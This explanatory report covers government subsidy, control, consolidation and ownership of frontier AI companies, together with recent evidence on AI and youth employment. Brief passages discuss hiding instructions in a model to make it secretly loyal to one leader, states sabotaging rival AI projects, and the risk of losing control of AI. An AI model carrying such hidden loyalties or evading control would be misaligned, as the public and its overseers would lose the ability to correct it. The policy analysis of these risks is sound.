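# State Ownership and Funding of Frontier AI, and Whether AI May Replace Human Labour

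## Two separate decisions: who controls AI, and what work it may do

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly sell access to their models through subscriptions to a chat assistant, metered use for businesses that build the model into their own software, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The model usually stays on servers that the company runs or rents, so the company can change the conditions of use or cut a customer off. Some developers instead publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can then run these open-weight models on any terms they like.

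Governments have several reasons to want more than a customer's influence over these companies. Defence officials care about the models' abilities in cyberattack and weapons design, and want to keep those abilities from rivals. Some politicians object that a small group of shareholders may collect most of the gains. Countries with no frontier company fear dependence on a foreign one, which is the usual argument for funding AI with public money. A government that expects AI to put many people out of work may also want a say over the technology.

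Yet a government can acquire an AI company without changing what its customers may do with the product. Who controls the AI is a separate decision from whether employers may use it to replace people. If a statute transfers the shares but has no provisions on labour, employers may still replace workers with AI.

### How much the state decides

A subsidy gives the state the least say over a company. The government provides grants, cheap loans or computing power, and the company keeps making its own decisions. The state can influence those decisions only through the terms it attaches, and a company that breaks them must repay or forgo the money.

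Control without ownership, often called soft nationalisation, goes further. The company stays private, but officials decide certain matters through reporting duties, contracts, security rules or the power to hold back a release. A government can add such powers one at a time, and with enough of them regulation becomes hard to distinguish from ownership. A company that needs a ministry's approval for its senior staff, foreign customers and new models still has private shareholders, but little of a private company's independence.

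Nationalisation transfers a company, or a controlling part of it, into state ownership. Private investors keep some of the shares in a partial nationalisation, while in a full one the state holds them all and can choose the managers, the research programme and the prices. How close a proposal for a public share, such as US senator Bernie Sanders's bill, comes to full nationalisation depends on the size of the stake and its voting rights.

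The ordering is rough, because a regulator who can block a release has more control than a treasury that owns a tenth of the company but has no vote.

Consolidation means combining frontier development that is now spread over several companies into one project, whoever owns it. It does not belong on the scale because private companies could merge their research under a government licence without nationalisation, and a state could buy three companies and let them compete.

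### What an owner can do

Full ownership of a company combines the rights to receive its profits, vote on its decisions, and set the terms on which customers may use its products. A government can acquire some of these rights without the others, as the US did twice in 2025. It took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board, which gave it a financial interest but little say in the company's decisions. In US Steel, it took a "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president veto moving production or jobs abroad.

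A right to a share of an AI company's profits gives the state no say over which work AI does. Suppose a public wealth fund, a state-managed fund that holds assets for the public, owns a fifth of a frontier company in non-voting shares. It receives a fifth of the dividends whether customers use the model to assist their clerks or replace them. If customers buy more AI to replace workers than to assist them, the fund earns more from replacement. The state can use this money to compensate people who lose work, which is important, but compensation doesn't preserve their jobs.

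Votes in an AI company do affect labour. They affect the company's own workforce, which is small compared with the number of people whose work the product can do. They also affect whether engineers build an agent that handles a customer's call from start to finish or a tool that prompts the human who takes the call.

The terms for customers probably matter most, because customers do most of the replacing. When a bank stops hiring clerks, the decision is the bank's. A shareholder vote at the AI company does not directly change that decision, but a clause in the contract between the two companies could. Frontier companies already forbid some uses of their models, and they could also forbid using one to fill the post of a dismissed worker. The state would not need to own any of the AI company to obtain such a clause, since a regulator could require it or a ministry could make it a condition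 of a subsidy. However, the bank could avoid the clause by buying from a competitor or running an open-weight model.

### Replacement and augmentation

Labour replacement is the use of AI to do work that a person would otherwise be employed to do, whether the employer dismisses a worker or never hires one. Augmentation is the use of AI to increase what a worker can do while the worker stays in the job. Both definitions concern jobs, but AI takes over or assists with tasks, and its effects on tasks do not translate directly into effects on jobs.

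A customer service representative resets passwords, explains bills, issues refunds, calms angry callers and judges when to make an exception. Suppose an employer has 100 representatives who each take 40 calls a day, or 4,000 in total. If AI handles 1,000 of the simpler calls on its own, 3,000 remain, which need 75 people. If the employer instead buys a tool that only drafts answers, and each representative can then take 50 calls a day, this is augmentation at the task level because a human still takes every call. But the 4,000 calls now need only 80 people. If the employer leaves 20 posts unfilled as people leave, it has replaced labour even though AI handles no call entirely on its own.

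Faster service may instead attract more callers, and at 5,000 calls a day all 100 representatives have work again. Economists at DG Trésor, the French treasury, describe both effects: AI can take over some workers' tasks, and it can raise productivity and with it the demand for labour. They conclude that existing studies cannot yet determine the total effect. The word "otherwise" in the definition of replacement makes a rule harder to draft. An inspector can see a dismissal, but identifying a hire that never happened requires an estimate of how many people the employer would have hired without the AI.

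### Four combinations

Since either kind of controller can permit or limit replacement, there are four combinations, and each has at least a near example.

| | Replacement permitted | Replacement limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Private control** | Klarna's customer service assistant, built with OpenAI (2024) | Illinois law against AI therapy (2025) |
| **State control** | Abu Dhabi's plan to automate government processes by 2027 | India's nationalised banks and their agreement on computers (1983) |

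Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, a change it could make without anyone's permission. Illinois lawmakers, who held no shares in any AI company, barred the use of AI to conduct therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative and supporting work. AI may therefore assist therapists there but not replace them. Abu Dhabi's government, by contrast, owns the institute that trains the Falcon models and aims to automate all government processes.

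The Indian case fits least well, because the technology was office computing and the state owned the employers rather than the makers of the machines. Still, the banks were mostly state-owned when they agreed with the unions to limit how many computers they would install and for what purposes. Those limits came from bargaining rather than from state ownership alone.

### The evidence on jobs so far

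How urgent the labour decision is depends partly on how much replacement is already under way, and on this the national studies disagree.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to automation by a language model. Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

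Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports the same pattern in customer service, where employment fell among young representatives but was stable or growing among older ones.

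Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell too, and young workers' departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted queries to Anthropic's Claude model by whether users handed over a task or worked on it with the model. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use was associated with small gains for workers over 40.

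Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates instead (Fortune, 2026), but that explanation has not held up well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths barely moved, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points, and adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI may be affecting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the written, codified knowledge that colleges teach, or graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons. The data cannot separate these two possibilities, and the gap is also smaller in national surveys than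 in the ADP sample. The 19% therefore measures how far employment has diverged between two groups of young workers, not how many jobs AI has taken, which is unknown.

In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But endings of permanent contracts had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively. When fewer people leave, fewer posts open up, so some of the fall in hiring may reflect the fall in departures. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

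Canada shows the opposite pattern. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most open to substitution by AI. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have been correcting for overhiring. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, also pointed to tariffs and immigration, whose effects are hard to separate from AI's.

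Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. The American figure counts people in full-time work at a fixed panel of firms, many of them large; the French figure counts new permanent contracts; and the Canadian figure is a hiring rate from a household survey of people aged 15 and over. None of these differences obviously explains why Canadian hiring held up better in the exposed jobs, and for now the Canadian result is a good reason not to base legislation on the American one.

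None of the studies finds a wave of dismissals. Any effect AI has had on employment so far has come mostly through hiring, so a law that only restricted layoffs would have missed most of it. Layoffs that employers blame on AI are weak evidence of its effect because, as DG Trésor notes, employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other motives. Genre and Parpais report from a survey of some 7,000 French firms that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that firms expect it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

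All of these figures also lag behind the technology. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next best models in its comparison. The French data end in March 2026, the American in June and the Canadian in August, all before employers could buy that model.

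A project with a clear brief and a finished product is easier to hand over to an AI agent than a whole job, and the best agent still fails on more than half of such projects. But these statistics are least likely to capture losses among freelancers. When a client gives a project to an AI agent instead of a freelancer, no employer dismisses anyone or leaves a post unfilled, so the loss appears in neither the American payroll sample nor the French count of permanent contracts.

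## Pooling frontier development in one national or allied project

Most plans for consolidation come from people worried about security and catastrophic accidents, and jobs hardly figure in them. These writers expect AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and soon afterwards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They doubt that competing private companies can handle either safely. Their plans differ over who would own the project, which countries could join and what would happen to companies that stayed outside.

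### A single US project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. The leading companies would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), possibly in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He compared this to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the researchers might stay on a contractor's payroll. The companies would supply the staff, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

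Aschenbrenner does not explain what would happen to a company that refused to merge. The government might take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that the Defense Production Act might allow this, though the act's reach is disputed.

The idea has had official support. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

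So far the US has done nothing on that scale. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting leaders of the country's largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it has no power of its own to make companies merge.

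### An allied partnership that absorbs companies in phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allies receive technology and the right to bid for subcontracts according to what they pay. (He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.)

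The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. The partnership would use those chips to build a computing cluster, probably in the US and protected by US security agencies, and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, it would buy each new generation of chips and train a new model, about every one to two years.

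The partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects only after this, and without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. A company that stayed outside could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. In the last phase, rivals such as China could use the project as a site for verifying agreements on AI, but could not join it.

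The allies matter because the US cannot make the chips alone. Nvidia designs them in the US, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Britain and Canada also have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have electricity. The money would come from government borrowing, technology companies and large investors. In return for their contributions, the allies would be consulted and given access, but would probably not get a vote. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and the allies to have influence because they could withdraw.

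All of this depends on frontier training needing more chips than an outsider can get. Belfield expected the cost of a training run to reach $10–100 billion within a decade. He concedes that his scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. A company that could reach the frontier with the previous generation of chips would have little reason to join.

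### An international laboratory or consortium

Some proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's members share the cost of machines that no small country could afford alone, and an AI laboratory would pool money, chips and researchers in the same way. However, CERN can admit rival states because particle physics has few military uses, while a frontier AI laboratory that did so would invite espionage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, also doubts that such a body could keep pace with companies. He points out that companies outside the laboratory would carry on as before unless their governments agreed to forbid frontier training.

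The most detailed of these designs, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes such a ban. It is based on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to their investment and use. The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The companies would supply the staff, and the founders would use their hold on the semiconductor supply chain to secure chips.

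Members would agree not to use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train any model outside the project without the project's permission. The project would also check that an approved outside model could not automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would receive a share of the project's profits and access to its models, while countries that broke it would lose all trade in AI. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, or companies could reach the frontier without exceeding it.

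The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Half the computing power would be in the US, but every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut down the data centres. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have on its own. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The US would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a deployment.

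The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the countries' shares counted, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the threshold alone, and the founders' separate agreement would be the only remaining check. This is probably a fixable drafting problem, since Forethought presents the design as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. A treaty could cap each country's share of the votes that count.

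### Security, racing and the value of a lead

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, because protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Belfield uses five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. In 2024 no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

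*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) accepts that a single project's weights would be harder to steal. But rivals would also want them more and might attack earlier, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small ones. The Manhattan Project leaked, most damagingly through the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. The government could also give several companies the same protection, or require them to install it. Security is therefore a good argument for government help, but a weak one for merging the companies.

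A more direct reason to merge is that it could reduce racing. A company that fears its competitors has an incentive to cut its safety testing short, and a single Western project would have no Western competitor to fear. But regulation could also restrain the race, and competition has some safety benefits, since companies have reason to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

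Aschenbrenner cares most about the race with China. He wants the US to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. A project a year ahead could delay its next training run by three months to investigate a warning sign and still finish first. Companies a few weeks apart couldn't do this without agreeing to slow down together.

It is much less certain that consolidation would lengthen the lead. Pooling chips would speed up the American effort, but bureaucracy would slow it, and China might respond by pooling its own. Forethought adds that stopping might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. The commission's recommendation illustrates this, because it makes racing the purpose of the programme. *The Hopium Wars* argues against democracies racing to AGI together, on the grounds that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it. If that is right,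 a few months' lead would not be enough.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take a similar view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. But they expect a national project to reduce misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier development everywhere.

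Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether consolidation is wise, but sets out how to make a project safer if it happens. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject each new training run. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. These rules would make it easier for a project to use its lead as Aschenbrenner intends, if the people in charge obeyed them.

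### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence should be under public authority because it will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies do not let company executives command such weapons. He writes that governments have constitutions, courts and generals who can refuse an illegal order, whereas the AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested." He would also involve Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

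The objection is that a single project would give the president too much power. Today a president who wanted to misuse AI would face several companies with comparable models, whose engineers would have the skill and motive to expose the misuse. Forethought argues that consolidation would remove these outsiders and make it easier to hide instructions in a model that made it loyal to one person. It tentatively concludes that consolidation is probably harmful for this reason, although its researchers stress how uncertain they are.

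Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the country does not guard against this by letting private companies keep nuclear weapons. The comparison overlooks that the existing safeguard works because a president needs people to carry out orders, and a general can refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI would allow widespread automation of policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work. A government that automated those jobs would need far fewer people to obey it. Limits on replacing human labour inside the state may therefore be one of the more important safeguards for a national project, though none of these plans includes them.

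Secrecy would make the problem worse. Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project while he was vice president, and only a few congressional leaders knew it existed. Belfield thinks allies would make such secrecy harder, because they and the companies would demand information before investing. In his judgement, among private, national and allied projects, a national one is the best for security but the worst for preventing misuse. He thinks an allied one is the best for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, preventing misuse and avoiding a race, but the least feasible. An ally that can only complain or withdraw may have little leverage once the US has the finished model, which is presumably why Forethought's design gives every founder a switch.

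### Lost talent and alarmed rivals

A secure project would be an unpleasant place to work. Staff at government facilities may have to be citizens, report their finances and drug use, seek approval for foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects similar rules to hurt recruitment and slow research at AI companies. A single project would also mean fewer independent attempts to find a better method, and a bad technical decision by its leaders would affect everyone.

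Supporters reply that more computing power could compensate for lost variety. Another reply, from Forethought, is that some of the best researchers would refuse to work for a purely American government project but might accept an international one, along with its security rules. People who fear rapid progress may not see slower research as a drawback. But that defence is hard to reconcile with the promise of a longer lead over China, because a slower project would be less likely to deliver one.

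Rivals' reactions are a more serious difficulty. A government that expected the US to win could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan as one way for China to slow the US down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) describes a related form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states hold back because each can sabotage the other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher point out that this largely depends on security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's work.

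This conflicts with the main argument for consolidation. The better a project protects its weights and data centres, the less a rival can see of it, and the more reason that rival has to act before the project is finished. Belfield proposes sharing evidence with rivals. An allied project would have to tell its members when a training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and it could pass some of this to China without giving away the model. That might calm a government that feared a surprise attack, but it would do less for one that feared coming second, which may be the more common fear.

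### Bostrom's alternative: let everyone buy shares

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in private companies whose shares people and states anywhere could buy, perhaps with a cap of around 20% for any one country. Different classes of share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes, with the more powerful classes going to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Governments would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but they would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. The companies would supply the staff and buy chips with investors' money, so governments would not have to raise trillions of dollars.

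The model works with one company or several. With one company, the government could waive competition law so that the company could buy its rivals, or deny chips to rivals that stayed outside. With several, the result would be close to the current arrangement, and Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo."

He argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation by the US, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If Americans held equal stakes in a national project and nobody else held any, it would be about 0.96. But the lower figure applies to AI only if people would own AI shares in the same pattern as other shares, and founders and early investors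 already hold large stakes in the AI companies. The comparison also leaves out inequality within the US, where a national project with equal stakes would be far more equal than the stock market.

Bostrom hopes that foreign investors would feel less need to race or to sabotage the American companies. He concedes that shares are not currently enough to make rival states give up their own projects. Critics also doubt that the US could credibly promise never to seize a company that had become central to its defence. Bostrom answers that investors still trust the US with their money, as the demand for its bonds suggests. Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors who have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom responds that moral blame is a better answer than retroactive financial punishment, and that higher taxes would be compatible with his model as long as they did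 not approach 100%.

A loosely worded promise against punitive taxes could give shareholders grounds to fight a later levy on AI profits to support displaced workers. A government that made such a promise would do well to name the taxes it might still raise.

### Whether employers would get the models

None of these plans has a rule on labour replacement. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will widely automate software engineering and other office work, but offers no policy for the people affected. Belfield says who should have access to the partnership's models and wants the benefits spread broadly, but sets no limit on how employers may use the models. Bostrom lists help for displaced workers among many tasks that would fall mostly to governments. He also warns that AI companies may get the blame for mass job losses, making them a tempting target for seizure, and he sees wide share ownership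 as some protection. Forethought's draft treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, yet it makes no provision for the people who now do those tasks.

In Aschenbrenner's version, a project built for security could keep its models away from employers for a while, protecting jobs as a side effect. He wants superintelligence to serve defence first, with civilian uses to follow once the danger has passed. He points to Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Bostrom also considers it possible that the US government would restrict sales of the most capable models to its own citizens. Forethought expects a single project to sell less access to advanced AI than several companies would, because it would have no competitors pushing it to sell.

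The allied and international versions would sell much sooner. After its first training run, Belfield's partnership would offer access directly or transfer the model to licensed companies and agencies in each member country. Companies would join it because they expect to profit. Members of Forethought's project would receive profits in proportion to their investment, so they would also want customers. A project's funding source may therefore matter more than its stated purpose. A project funded by Congress can hold its models back, but one that owes returns to investors will be under pressure to sell. Employers with large wage bills are obvious buyers.

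Some remedies for concentrated power would add to this pressure. One would confine the central project to the initial, most expensive stage of training, and private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it. This would stop the project from charging monopoly prices or shaping the technology to suit itself. It would also give employers cheaper and better tools for replacing workers, so a government that wanted both to disperse power and to limit replacement would need a separate labour rule.

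Even a project that sold nothing would leave existing models on the market. Belfield would let outside companies build smaller models, and Forethought would allow any model below the threshold. Employers could keep using the agents they already have, including those built on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A security project might delay the replacement of workers by the most capable systems, but the delay would end when officials decided that the danger had passed, whatever the state of the labour market. The project might also replace labour without selling access to its models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the speculative possibility that the first project to develop superintelligence could quickly automate more than 99% of the economy.

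The designs differ in who could limit the replacement of human workers. In Belfield's partnership, each member country could attach conditions to the licences of the companies that sell the model there, so Germany could restrict replacing workers while the US permitted it. In Forethought's consortium, deployment is a major decision, so four founders worried about unemployment could refuse their consent until the terms of access included a limit. Aschenbrenner's project has no equivalent step, so Congress would have to set a limit, most easily when it first appropriates the money.

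## Taking a public share or full ownership of the companies

Public ownership does not require a merger. In 2026, American politicians, executives and writers proposed several forms of it, from a gift of 5% of the shares to the takeover of whole companies.

### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, made the most detailed proposal in June 2026, when he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Senate bill S. 4825). The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in shares. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, and a seven-member commission would vote them under a mandate that includes worker welfare.

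The bill would give the Treasury half of each company in newly created shares. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, which would then hold 100 of 200. The old shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. If the company later issued more shares, to investors or as staff pay, it would owe the Treasury an equal number, which would keep the public's stake at half. The bill would override any company rule that stood in the way, though the courts might not accept this.

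The tax would fall on any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which includes many that are not frontier companies. The bill counts receipts from data centres, chips and other hardware, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia would owe half of its AI business, and so would a maker of warehouse robots with receipts above the threshold, even if it had never trained a language model. A company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity. The owners of a company just below the threshold might do better to sell it for cash to a larger company that had already paid the tax, which could concentrate the industry further.

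Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI work. As Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the new AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend to it or share directors with it. Google's shareholders would therefore not lose half of the search business. But the separation would also cut the AI work off from the advertising income that helps pay for it, and 90 days is very little time to divide a company whose products all use the same models.

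Sanders's bill had no cosponsors the day after he introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. Unless it is enacted first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

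### OpenAI's 5% and the White House talks

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a public stake to President Trump in early 2025, long before Sanders wrote his bill. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July 2026 Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund. OpenAI's own 5% would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion it sought from investors in September.

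Trump liked the general idea. He told reporters in June that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that the discussions concerned companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as payments to households.

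Fortune noted in June that the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting the shares in a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to finance Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. A wealth fund would keep the shares together, so an official could vote them as a block, whereas spreading them over millions of children's accounts would probably leave the state with no say in how the companies are run.

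The talks appear to have made no progress since. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had not joined them. On September 29 Trump signed a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as self-regulation, and neither article mentions shares.

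A month later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It has put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Altman proposed a gift of the same size, but Anthropic's fund belongs to the company rather than the state.

### Nationalising a company that fails

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would have the US government wait to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic until the markets reject them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argued that investors might soon conclude that these companies will never make enough money. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models are also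 much alike, and some developers give away open-weight models that are nearly as good.

If the companies collapsed, the government would take them over and split each in two. The researchers would work in national laboratories supervised by Congress, and the data centres would become utilities, like a city's water supply, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and staff would earn civil service salaries. The public models would carry no advertising, and their developers would use only licensed data.

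Schneier and Sanders also want the laboratories to make AI useful to society instead of pursuing the "anti-social goal of supplanting humans" with AGI. This is the closest the essay comes to a position on labour replacement, but it is only a goal for researchers. A utility that sold computing power to everyone would still sell it to employers who wanted to replace their clerks, unless its licence forbade this.

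A government that waits for an AI company to collapse could buy it cheaply, but the collapse may not come. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and holds $131 billion. OpenAI looks more exposed. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A takeover would also involve costs beyond the price of the shares. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a government that kept the company running would have to honour or renegotiate those contracts.

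The case for a takeover also depends on why the company failed. If it failed because free models had become just as good, the public would already have most of what it needed, and the government could run those models on its own computers. The case is stronger if the company had good researchers and products but had borrowed too much. Even then, the researchers might leave. The essay answers that they could leave only if some private laboratory still paid more. That answer works in a general crash, but if OpenAI failed while Google prospered, Google would hire the best of them.

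| | Size of stake | Compulsory? | Votes | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Senator Sanders's bill** | 50% of every class of share | Yes | Yes, with board seats | Public control and shared gains |
| **Altman's idea** | 5% | No | Unclear, and of little weight at 5% | A stake in AI-driven growth for every citizen |
| **White House talks** | Undisclosed | No | Undisclosed | A "partnership" that makes AI more popular |
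| **Schneier and Sanders** | The whole company | Takeover after a market failure | Full control | AI as a public good |

### How many votes half the equity buys

Owning half of a company's equity does not always bring half of the votes. Founders often keep control by giving themselves a special class of share, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class. Anthropic's structure, which Lichtenberg describes from the company's October filing, shows how much the difference between equity and votes can matter.

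The public will buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on the profits. Together, these shares never have more than 49.9% of the votes, however many exist. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a jointly owned company. It pays no dividends, but it lets them decide almost everything that shareholders vote on. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have a claim on the profits but no votes.

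Suppose that the government acquired part of this company. Its votes would depend on which shares it received.

| The government's holding | Votes on most matters |
|---|---|
| 5% of Class A | 2.5% |
| 50% of Class A | 24.95% |
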